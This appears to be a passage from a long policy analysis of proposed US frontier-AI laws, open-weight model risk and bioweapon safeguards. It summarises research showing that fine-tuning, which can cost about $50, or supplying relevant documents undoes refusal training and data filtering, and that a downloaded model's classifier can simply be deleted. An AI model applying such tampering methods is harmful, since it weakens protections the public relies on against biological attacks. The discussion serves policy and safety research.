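The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the most detailed of the current federal bills, combines several of these designs. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and sorts their developers into three tiers.

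| Tier | Revenue over three years | Spending on AI development over three years | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Write and follow a framework; hire an auditor every year; register |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed evaluator |

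The middle tier could include a heavily funded start-up with few sales, which the state laws mostly exempt. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the thresholds but not lower them, even if dangerous models became much cheaper to train.

The bill would require a large developer to publish a framework and comply with it, as California and New York do. It lists nine subjects for the framework to cover, including how the developer uses outsiders to assess whether its mitigations work. Unlike New York's law, the bill does not list applying mitigations as a separate item.

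Within 180 days of enactment, the Under Secretary would have to set minimum requirements for frameworks that address "at a minimum" the listed subjects. The Under Secretary might go further and require every developer whose model could help a novice with a pathogen to include a classifier in its framework and state how well it performs. Because developers must comply with their frameworks, they would in effect have to keep the classifier at the stated level.

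Developers would object that the official may decide what a framework must describe, but not which safeguards a company must run. They could cite the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, which calls the rulemaking power "narrow". According to the summary, frameworks must also conform to the minimum requirements, but the clause that obliges developers to write a framework does not mention those requirements, and the fines are for violating the section that contains this clause. A court would probably read the two provisions together, but a clearer bill would make the link explicit.

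### Evaluators who recommend but cannot compel

A very large developer would have to hire a licensed evaluator, which the bill calls an independent verification organization. At least every six months, the evaluator would report on whether the developer's safeguards were adequate. It would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften it first. The duty to hire an evaluator would begin a year after the first evaluator with room for clients got its licence, so a slow start to licensing would delay the evaluations.

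The bill defines adequate mitigation as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A useful model can pass this test easily. Suppose a model brings $50 billion a year in benefits, and running it without a classifier creates $5 billion a year in expected losses from attacks. The model would pass without a classifier, even if one costing $100 million a year would prevent most of those losses. The negligence formula described earlier instead compares the classifier's cost with the losses it would prevent, and on these figures the classifier is clearly worth its cost.

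If the evaluator found the safeguards inadequate, it would recommend corrective actions, such as restoring a classifier. The developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done or intended to do. The evaluator would then give its opinion of that response, and the developer would have to send that opinion to the Under Secretary.

But the bill does not clearly punish a developer for ignoring the recommendation. Its list of violations includes refusing the evaluator access, failing to file a response and misrepresenting facts in the report to the Under Secretary, but not failing to carry out a corrective action. A developer could apparently reply, truthfully and on time, that it planned to do nothing. The bill does require the Under Secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", and those rules might create a duty to act. Even then, the fines for developers apply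 to breaches of particular subsections and probably would not cover a breach of those rules.

Evaluators would have good reason to recommend a classifier. An evaluator would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. Developers would have to publish a redacted copy of each report, which could embarrass them. But developers would choose their own evaluators and could look for lenient ones.

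An employee who knew that the company had disabled a classifier would get little help from the bill. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists whistleblower protections in the draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June, but the July bill omits them. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, points out that employees could report incidents to the Under Secretary confidentially but could still lose their jobs for doing so. Removing a safeguard also does not meet the bill's definition of an incident.

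### Is removing a classifier a "substantial modification"?

Under the state laws, a developer can argue that it has not modified a model if the parameters are the same. The FRONTIER Act would make that argument much weaker. It defines a substantial modification as "a significant change in how such model is deployed" that calls for an assessment of catastrophic risk. Removing a classifier changes how the developer deploys the model, and if the last risk assessment relied on the classifier, the developer would need a new assessment.

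The bill's three examples are enabling a new kind of fine-tuning, releasing the model's parameters and adding a feature. A developer might reply that each of these gives users something new and none takes a safeguard away. But releasing the parameters is dangerous largely because it lets people run the model without safeguards, so removing a classifier fits the examples fairly well and probably counts. Whether raising its threshold counts is less certain. The Under Secretary would have to write criteria, which could settle both questions.

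The developer would only have to publish a report on the modified model, including the results of its risk assessments, before or at the same time as making the change. It would not need permission to switch off the classifier.

The bill's definition of "material modification" may matter more. A large developer would have 30 days to publish a justification for any material modification of its framework, and the definition includes a significant change in the mitigation of catastrophic risk "carried out pursuant to such framework". A company that had promised only "appropriate mitigations" might therefore have to explain why it switched off its classifier, even if it had not changed a word of the framework. A developer would argue that the definition covers changes to the document and not to the company's practice. If the broader reading prevailed, the bill would largely prevent a company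 with a vague framework from removing a classifier without telling anyone.

### Orders that depend on specified safeguards

Section 8 is the only part of the bill that could directly compel a company to run a classifier. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The restriction could depend on whether the company had "specified safeguards" in place, so the Secretary could bar a developer from offering a model to the public without a bioweapon classifier.

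The threshold is lower than the word "imminent" suggests. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of a disaster. Read literally, this covers a present risk of a disaster that may be far off. A court might find that reading too broad, since it would cover almost any unprotected model with dangerous knowledge.

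The Secretary could start with a provisional order, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. That order would lapse after 45 days at most. The developer could ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding of imminent risk. Anyone who violated an order could owe up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could lead to ten years in prison.

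These time limits protect companies from an arbitrary official, but they make section 8 a poor way to require developers to keep their classifiers permanently. Suppose a developer restores its classifier, the Secretary lifts the order, and the developer switches the classifier off again a year later. The Secretary could not issue another provisional order on the same subject unless the facts were "materially different". The Secretary would argue that the second removal met that test, and the developer would disagree. An order that stayed in force, with regular renewals, would avoid the problem.

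The bill would also make section 8 the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk, so it would prevent a repeat of the June directive on those grounds. Officials could still try to cite another danger, such as foreign military use, which was one of the grounds in June.

### Anthropic's two proposals

Anthropic has published one proposal and privately circulated another, and it would have to comply with either if Congress adopted it. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that transparency alone is no longer enough and that the government should have legal authority to block dangerous deployments. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June 2026, gives the details. The duties it proposes for developers do not include running a classifier.

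The framework would require a developer to publish a system card, a document describing a model's abilities and risks, when it deploys a model for general access with "materially weaker safeguards" than an earlier model of comparable or greater capability. This would clearly apply to a company that kept the classifier on its old model and released an equally capable new model without one. It would less clearly apply to a company that switched off the classifier on a model already in use, because that might not count as "deploying" a model. It would not cover a version with weaker safeguards offered only to selected customers, since that is not general access.

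Developers would also publish a report every six months on their overall risks and the mitigations for each threat. If a company removed a classifier the day after one report, the public might have to wait half a year for the next report. Within six months of the law's enactment, developers would have to start using an outside evaluator, who would publish a review of their reports.

One of the options Anthropic offers for stronger enforcement would let an agency fine a company, or restrict a model already in use, if the company's own assessment or the outside evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could not act on its own assessment of the risk. This would prevent officials from inventing a danger, but it would also prevent them from acting if both assessments underestimated the risk.

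The draft bill that Anthropic showed to members of Congress in October would grant a narrow version of this power. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model, and no other part of the government could suspend one. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary issue the order first and defend it afterwards. It would also require evaluators to obtain a licence, while the draft would only have them register with the department. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He seems right, at least about the power to block models. Anthropic has an obvious reason to want a judge involved, since it lost access to its own best models for nearly three weeks in June.

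### The AI Kill Switch Act and a duty of care

The AI Kill Switch Act, also introduced on 23 July by Democrat Ted Lieu of California and Republican Nathaniel Moran of Texas, would require developers to be able to stop their systems. The required abilities include ending users' access, suspending accounts or risky uses, and shutting the whole system down (Rep. Lieu's office, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order anything from limits on a model's capabilities to a complete shutdown.

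A company could use a classifier to suspend risky uses, since it has to recognise biology questions before it can block them. The bill would require the company to have that ability ready, but would not require it to block anything until the department issued an order. Fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order.

Senator Marsha Blackburn has proposed a general duty of care, which her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* describes as requiring developers to prevent and mitigate foreseeable harm "to users". A court could treat a cheap, effective classifier as part of reasonable care even if the statute didn't mention classifiers. However, most people killed in a biological attack would not be users of the model, so the duty as summarised might not protect them.

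### What would happen to state laws

Preemption, by which a federal law overrides state law, has been the most contested part of these proposals. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December, President Trump instead told a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have overridden state rules for three years. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026), Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would stop states from responding to new harms.

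The FRONTIER Act, as it stands in the U.S. House of Representatives, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. The bill has no three-year limit. Rep. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets in its summary, although the word "new" might seem to spare existing laws. The bill sets no later start date for preemption, but developers would have up to a year to publish their federal frameworks. For much of that year, states and the federal government might both be unable to enforce a promise to run a classifier.

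A state law that only required a classifier might survive, because it would not concern transparency, audits or incident reports. But the state could not require an outside tester to check the classifier or the developer to report its failures. Developers would also point to a clause that preserves state rules on the use of AI only if those rules place no obligations on developers about how they release models. States could still make classifiers a condition of their own contracts.

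Industry groups want one national set of AI rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association estimates that overriding state AI laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035. Based on its own assumptions, the association expects most of that to come from extra tax revenue as AI is adopted faster. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, so it is little help in judging the cost of three laws about catastrophic risk.

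On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in force. A state could then require a bioweapon classifier with much more confidence that the requirement would stand. Trahan has not released the full text. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

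Anthropic's position has also changed, or at least become less clear. In June it wrote that Congress should override state law only with a federal regime as strong as the measures in its framework. Its October draft would override some state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting. Anthropic can say that its framework allowed for lighter requirements at first, but a state legislator could fairly ask whether the draft meets that condition.

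### When the Congress ends

The 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and every bill it has not passed will expire. Members can introduce the same text in the next Congress, but it will get a new number and go back to committee.

| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Closest it comes to requiring a classifier | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | In House committees since 23 July | Minimum rules for frameworks; emergency orders tied to safeguards | Overrides rules on transparency, audits and incident reports |
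| Trahan's revision | Summary published, no full text | Not settled without the text | Overrides only weaker laws |
| Anthropic's draft | Private draft | Disclosure, outside evaluation and a court-ordered halt | Overrides some rules on the same three subjects |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | In the House Homeland Security Committee | Ability to suspend risky uses | No override in its sponsor's announcement |

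Some members of Congress still hope to act in December. Lieu said in November that Congress could pass his bill before the session ends, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026). Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reports that House Republicans want to pass Obernolte's bill from the summer before they lose their majority. As Vedomosti describes it, that bill would fund a federal centre for AI standards. The FRONTIER Act does not mention such a centre, so Obernolte may have meant the broader June package.

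Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. That should favour Trahan's version over Obernolte's. But the Democrats will need either President Trump's signature or many Republican votes to override a veto, which takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 and 67 votes if everyone is present. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds bipartisan support for compulsory safety frameworks but expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

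### Calder under the two bills

Suppose Congress had passed the FRONTIER Act as introduced, all its duties were in force, and Calder was a very large developer when it switched off its classifier on 1 March.

If Calder's framework named the classifier and Calder had not amended the framework, the company would owe a fine of up to $1 million for each day of the violation. That maximum is more than three times the amount Calder saves by not running the classifier, which is about $274,000 a day. The US Attorney General, or a state attorney general who had signed up to receive reports under the Act, could also ask a court to make Calder comply.

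Calder could still amend its framework before switching off the classifier, unless the Under Secretary's minimum rules required one. It would then have to publish a justification by 31 March. If removing the classifier counts as a substantial modification, as it probably does, Calder would also have to publish a new risk assessment by the time it switched the classifier off. Neither document would need approval.

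The evaluator might not learn of the removal at once, because the bill gives it access to records on request but does not require the developer to report each change. Suppose it did learn of the removal and decided on 1 April that its last favourable finding no longer held. It would have until 8 April to send a supplemental report recommending that Calder restore the classifier. If the report arrived that day, Calder would have to answer by 15 April and could refuse the recommendation. The evaluator would then have another week to give its opinion, and Calder would have to send both documents to the Under Secretary by 29 April.

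The Secretary of Commerce would then have to decide whether the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. If so, the Secretary could forbid Calder to offer it to the public without a classifier, and each day Calder disobeyed could cost it up to $10 million, about 36 times the daily saving. Calder would probably comply within hours. If the Secretary thought that refusal training was enough, or did not want to restrict an American company, Calder could continue without the classifier.

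The AI Kill Switch Act would require less. Calder could switch off the classifier on 1 March without breaking the law, as long as it could still suspend accounts and stop the model. It would have to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, but removing a safeguard is not obviously one of them. The department might step in after a user got serious help with a pathogen, but only if Calder noticed, which would be less likely without the classifier.

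## Can a mandate reach models whose weights are public?

A law can make a developer run a bioweapon classifier on its own servers, but that classifier doesn't cover copies of the model running on other people's computers. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, or weights, for anyone to download, so a strict duty to keep a classifier on such a model could amount to a ban on publishing it. The most promising alternative is to remove dangerous biology from the training data. In experiments this has lasted longer than other safeguards built into the weights, but researchers estimate that someone with suitable data could undo it for less than $100.

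### Why the classifier stays behind

A developer could include a classifier in the download, but the user could delete the code that calls it. Refusal training changes the weights themselves, but a user can undo it by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on new examples. According to the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a developer that publishes a model's weights also permanently loses the ability to control who has access, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model.

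Suppose a statute forbids companies to offer a capable model unless a classifier screens every exchange, and Calder, the invented developer from earlier, wants to publish its model's weights. If the duty covers only the service Calder runs, Calder can publish the weights, and anyone planning an attack will use a downloaded copy. If the duty covers every copy, Calder cannot comply, because it cannot control what strangers do on their own machines. The statute would then prohibit open release of every model it covered, perhaps without mentioning open models.

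The EU's AI Act raises a milder version of this problem. A developer must keep the biological risk of its most capable models acceptable for as long as they are on the market, but it cannot add a safeguard to copies that people have already downloaded. The protection in the weights would have to be good enough at release and remain so as attackers' methods improved.

### A model that never learned the biology

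In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that had never read about dangerous biology would be harder to misuse. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (word fragments). To build the filter, they used another AI model to list key terms from about 24,000 documents on sensitive biology, then flagged any training document that contained at least two of those terms. The strong filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set. In a weaker version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents in the last stage of training and put the harmless ones back. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

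The researchers tested the models with harmless multiple-choice questions about biology related to weapons. A model could score 46% on the original test by always choosing the longest answer, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a harder format, where the model rated each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

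The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens on those topics. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning more than ten times as long as models protected by the best earlier methods. One of those methods, circuit breaking, trains a finished model to scramble its processing of harmful topics. That protection quickly failed when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text, while the same fine-tuning had no effect on the filtered models.

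Filtering has a serious gap, though. A filtered model could still answer correctly when the researchers gave it a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking helped here, so the two methods work well together. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the relevant text, as anyone who has downloaded the weights can do.

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) later put the computing cost of one such attack at about $50 in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. Finding the data may be harder. The set of documents and questions used in *Deep Ignorance* cost more than $200,000 to create, and a truly dangerous one would require rarer expertise. But an attacker interested in a single pathogen might need much less.

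### Follow-up experiments in 2026

Leading open models have far more than 6.9 billion parameters, so it matters whether filtering works better or worse as models grow. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) found that it works better. The study used medicine as a stand-in for weapons knowledge because the models it trained were too small to show dangerous abilities. When individual tokens were removed from the training documents, the largest model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Removing whole documents weakened the model less, to about the level of an unfiltered model trained with one-thirtieth of the computation.

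Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further by training their models to be worse at medicine. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that pushed the model away from predicting medical text correctly. Their largest model then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered one, about 20 times as many as after filtering alone. That is a big improvement, but 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of what the model had processed in training.

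Filtering alone failed after 100,000 tokens in this experiment and withstood hundreds of millions in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi tested when the model could predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tested whether it could answer specific questions. Answering questions is closer to what an attacker wants, although neither study measured whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

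*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes a way to keep virology knowledge available to some users. The researchers added small modules to a model and directed most of what it learned from virology papers into one of them. Deleting that module left a model that performed much like one trained without the papers. A developer could publish the weights without the virology module and offer the complete model to vetted scientists on its own servers. Some of the researchers work for Anthropic, which already uses classifiers for a similar arrangement.

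| Study | Largest model | Knowledge removed | Result of trying to restore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | Biology related to weapons | Resisted up to 305 million tokens, but failed when attackers also supplied relevant text |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Medicine | Ten times as resistant as a leading method applied after training |
| Roland and colleagues | 5 billion | Virology and three other subjects | About as resistant as filtering, in a test with only 0.5 million tokens |
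| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion | Medicine | Undone with 2.09 million tokens |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion (protein model) | Viral proteins | Undone for $47 to $79 of computing |

A regulator should be wary of results that come only from a safeguard's inventors. *TamperBench* (2026), a set of tests covering 21 open models and nine kinds of tampering, cites earlier research in which outside testers found that the best defences last only several hundred fine-tuning steps, though inventors often report thousands or tens of thousands. A much larger model might also work out some of the missing facts from general science, which small models cannot do.

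### How far behind are open models?

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that UK AISI put the gap in hacking ability between leading open and closed models at four to seven months, down from six to ten months in early 2025. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, quotes the institute as finding a larger gap outside its narrow cyber tasks, so the gap in biology may also be larger.

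The gap between closed and open models limits how long a classifier on a closed model can protect the public. If open models caught up in biology as fast as in hacking, one would match Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, by about January 2027. Even if catching up took two years, a mandate that covered only closed models would only delay the danger. The delay could still be valuable if governments used it to improve DNA screening or vaccines.

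Government testers have published more about hacking than about biology in these models. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking in the tests, and Moonshot has since published the weights. NIST also published an earlier American assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which covered hacking, software engineering, scientific knowledge and mathematics. Neither assessment was designed to test biological safeguards, and weak safeguards against hacking are only indirect evidence about them.

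*Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, provides more direct evidence. SecureBio measured how often models refuse dangerous biology requests and how often they wrongly refuse harmless ones, and found the strongest protections in a handful of highly capable closed models. Even a good score for an open model measures only how it behaves before someone fine-tunes it.

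### What a law could require of open models

The simplest choice is to exempt open models. UK AISI notes that open weights give users a dependable base that the provider cannot change, and allow safety research that closed models do not. An exemption would preserve these benefits, but it would also let a company avoid a classifier mandate by publishing its model's weights. The EU's AI Act contains a partial exemption, which excuses open-source models from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risk.

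A legislature could instead require an assessment before release. Testers would have to attack the model as a real user could, by fine-tuning it on relevant biology and giving it documents to read. The law would also have to set the testers' budget, because a model that withstands a $50 attack may not withstand a $50,000 one. The FRONTIER Act would require only a published risk assessment, which nobody would have to approve. The bill's emergency orders could stop a developer from distributing the weights further but could not recall copies already downloaded.

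Companies that host models could also have duties, depending on what they do. A site such as Hugging Face, which stores weights for download, could check that a model had passed its assessment and remove it if not. The EU already requires hosting services to have a system for handling reports of illegal content. But removal works poorly once a file is popular. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model, and within about a week someone had shared the weights on a public file-sharing network.

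Companies other than the original developer run open models on their own servers and charge customers to use them. These companies could also run a classifier, so a law could require one from whoever offers the model to the public. This seems the best way to combine open release with classifiers, because many users depend on such services. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, needs about 500 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary home computer has. A determined attacker could still rent servers and install the model without a classifier, or use a smaller model at home. The requirement would therefore work best against people with little money or technical skill, the people classifiers are mainly meant to stop.

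The last option is to require developers to filter their training data. A developer can switch off a classifier in seconds, but to undo filtering it would have to train the model again on what it left out. Filtering is weaker against users, because anyone with the right documents can train a downloaded copy on them, while customers on a developer's service cannot switch off its classifier. The rule would also take useful knowledge away from legitimate biologists, unless the developer kept a fuller version for them.

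A filtering rule would also need to cover people who teach a model the biology that was filtered out and publish the result. The Commission's guidelines generally treat someone who modifies a model as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. The attack in *Deep Ignorance* used roughly 0.06%. Someone could therefore undo the filtering and publish the altered weights, probably without taking on any of a provider's duties under the AI Act.

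### Biological design models

Specialised biological models learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. They can predict how a mutation will affect a protein or propose a new protein, which makes them useful for designing drugs and vaccines. According to Hopkins, a chatbot might help more people attempt an attack, while a biological model might help a skilled person make a much worse pathogen. Developers often publish these models openly, and one survey of 375 biological AI tools found that only 3% had any safeguards.

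A classifier trained on conversations is a poor fit for models that design proteins, because the user may enter only a string of letters representing a protein, without asking a question or stating a purpose. *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, from LatchBio, a company that sells software to biologists, describes the same difficulty in general-purpose AI systems doing laboratory analysis. The systems tended to react to the wording of a request, so they could refuse routine work that contained an alarming word and miss a hazard hidden in a protein structure file. A classifier for sequences could compare a model's designs with known dangerous ones, but anyone running the model on their own computer could leave the classifier out.

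Developers have therefore relied mostly on filtering training data. The developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants, and those of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out many viral proteins. Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at UK AISI, tested filtering by training protein models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral data. Filtering made the largest models worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins and left their predictions for other proteins almost unchanged. But most of the damage was to predictions about retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. Predictions about the family that includes influenza hardly got worse, which is troubling because influenza has caused pandemics.

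The researchers then fine-tuned the largest filtered model on the missing proteins. It matched the unfiltered model's general performance on viral proteins after 12 to 20 hours on a single advanced chip. The compute required rose with model size, so filtering might be harder to undo in much larger models. The missing data is easier to obtain here than for chatbots, because most of the relevant sequences are already public.

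It is unclear whether EU law covers biological models. The Commission's guidelines say that a general-purpose model is normally one that was trained with more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. In November 2025 Hopkins argued that this wording appears to leave out biological models, even large ones such as ESM3-large, which took about 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train. She suggested that the AI Office could include them either by treating protein and DNA sequences as language or by using a clause for exceptional cases in which a model can do a wide range of different tasks. The first reading is strained because the guidelines' examples mention natural language, though she points out that the list is not exhaustive.

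Even if that argument succeeded, the Commission would have to designate ESM3-large individually before the duty to reduce biological risk applied, because the model was trained with only a tenth of the computation at which the Act presumes systemic risk. The American state laws do not cover it, because their thresholds are 100 times the computation it used. Computing thresholds suit general-purpose models, which need a lot of training before they become dangerous in any field, but a small model trained only on viruses might become dangerous with much less.

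Some researchers would regulate the data instead. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and Hanke, 2026) proposes sorting pathogen data into five levels by how much it could contribute to dangerous abilities in an AI model, with rules for newly created data. It reports that more than 100 researchers at a recent conference endorsed controls on data. The protein experiments give the idea some support, because the models needed data from a virus family to become good at predicting that family's proteins, and data from other families did not help much. Data controls could therefore keep future models from learning about newly studied features of a pathogen, but they would do little about the sequences that anyone can already download.

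### Developers in other countries

A national mandate has least effect on a foreign company that publishes its weights and has no staff or assets in the country. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Chinese developers are embracing open release, which researchers say is narrowing the gap with the United States. This makes the mandate's limited reach matter more, because if the United States banned open release by its own companies, an attacker could download a Chinese model instead.

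Governments can still pressure foreign developers that want customers. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever the company is based, and the Commission can restrict a model's access to that market. Moonshot would have a reason to comply if it wanted to sell services to European businesses, but a developer that only wanted to give its model away would have much less to lose.

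The US Department of Commerce can prohibit technology from companies under the control of foreign adversaries. In 2024 it used this power to stop Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, from selling its software in the United States. It might similarly forbid American companies from hosting a foreign model that had failed a biological assessment, although a ban on sharing published weights could face a free speech challenge. Export controls, which the department used against Anthropic in June, would be less useful because they restrict what leaves the United States and generally do not apply to software that anyone can freely obtain.

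A hosting ban would make a foreign model harder for Americans to find and run, but it would not stop someone abroad from using the model to start an epidemic that could reach the United States. The developer's own government is much better placed to act before release. China could, for instance, add questions about biological weapons to those its registered AI services must refuse, but that rule would cover only the hosted services. To address downloaded copies, it would have to require Chinese developers to test their models against fine-tuning before publishing the weights, and to withhold the weights of any model that failed.

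## Should such safeguards be mandatory?

If an AI model helps someone release a pathogen, most victims will have had no dealings with the company that built the model. The company saves money by leaving out a classifier, while the public bears most of the added risk. Governments often regulate in that situation, for example by limiting what a factory may discharge into a river.

A mandate would also stop one careless company from undoing the work of the others. Suppose five developers offer equally capable models, and four of them run classifiers that stop 95% of dangerous requests. An attacker can use the fifth model, so the public gets little protection until that developer installs a classifier too. This is a better reason for a law than the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, because it applies even if no company ever drops its classifier. (It is weaker where attackers can download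 a capable model, since a mandate has little hold on copies.)

The potential harm is also very large. Amodei argues that people seldom have both the skill to make a biological weapon and the wish to use one. Those with the skill usually have long training and a career to lose. He fears that AI will give the skill to people who have only the wish, and that an attack could kill millions.

At that scale, a classifier is worth its cost even if it makes an attack only slightly less likely. In the invented example used earlier, Calder's classifier costs $100 million a year and an attack does $5 trillion of damage, so the classifier is worth running if it lowers the yearly chance of an attack by more than one in 50,000. Nobody can measure a reduction that small, so the two sides argue from indirect evidence.

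### Does AI actually help novices?

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory experiment so far, which found no clear benefit to novices from using AI models. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet. The other 76 used the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on tasks that model how to build a virus from its genetic sequence, without being taught the methods. The staff who judged the results did not know which group had produced them. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial did not test those safeguards.

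The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), against five without it (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells (69% succeeded, against 55%), and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers later pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

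That range excludes a very large effect but not a worrying one. It includes the doubling, but not the tripling, that Amodei said models of the same period might provide. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. By a standard formula, a trial would need about 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6% to 12%.

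Sceptics attribute the result to a lack of practical skill. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* argues that instructions have been easy to find for decades, but that using them takes skill, which biologists learn from a mentor and through repeated failure. Even moving small amounts of liquid accurately can take a student dozens of attempts. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) replies that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports both sides. More than half of the internet group taught themselves to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to depend on hands-on training, but very few people in either group completed the whole sequence.

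Part of the failure also came from bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), written for SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, re-examined the participants' notebooks and chat transcripts. To assemble the DNA, participants first had to choose the right pieces from a list of 17, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original paper counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, but many of them had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. Of those, 12 (41%) succeeded at the hands-on work, about twice the rate the original count implied.

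Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so the trial's result is a poor guide to current models. But the reanalysis did not test novices using newer models, so we don't know how many more novices would finish.

AI helps much more in tests done on a computer. For *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those without, and beat experts on three of the four tests that experts also took. *Novice Uplift?*, a post on the blog Thinking A.I.des, objects that the fourfold figure hides low scores, which it puts at 5% without AI and 17% with it.

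About 90% of the participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. Only 11% used Claude Opus 4, the first Anthropic model with bioweapon classifiers, so their experience is weak evidence about classifiers in particular. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, which suggests that people who learn to use the models better could gain more.

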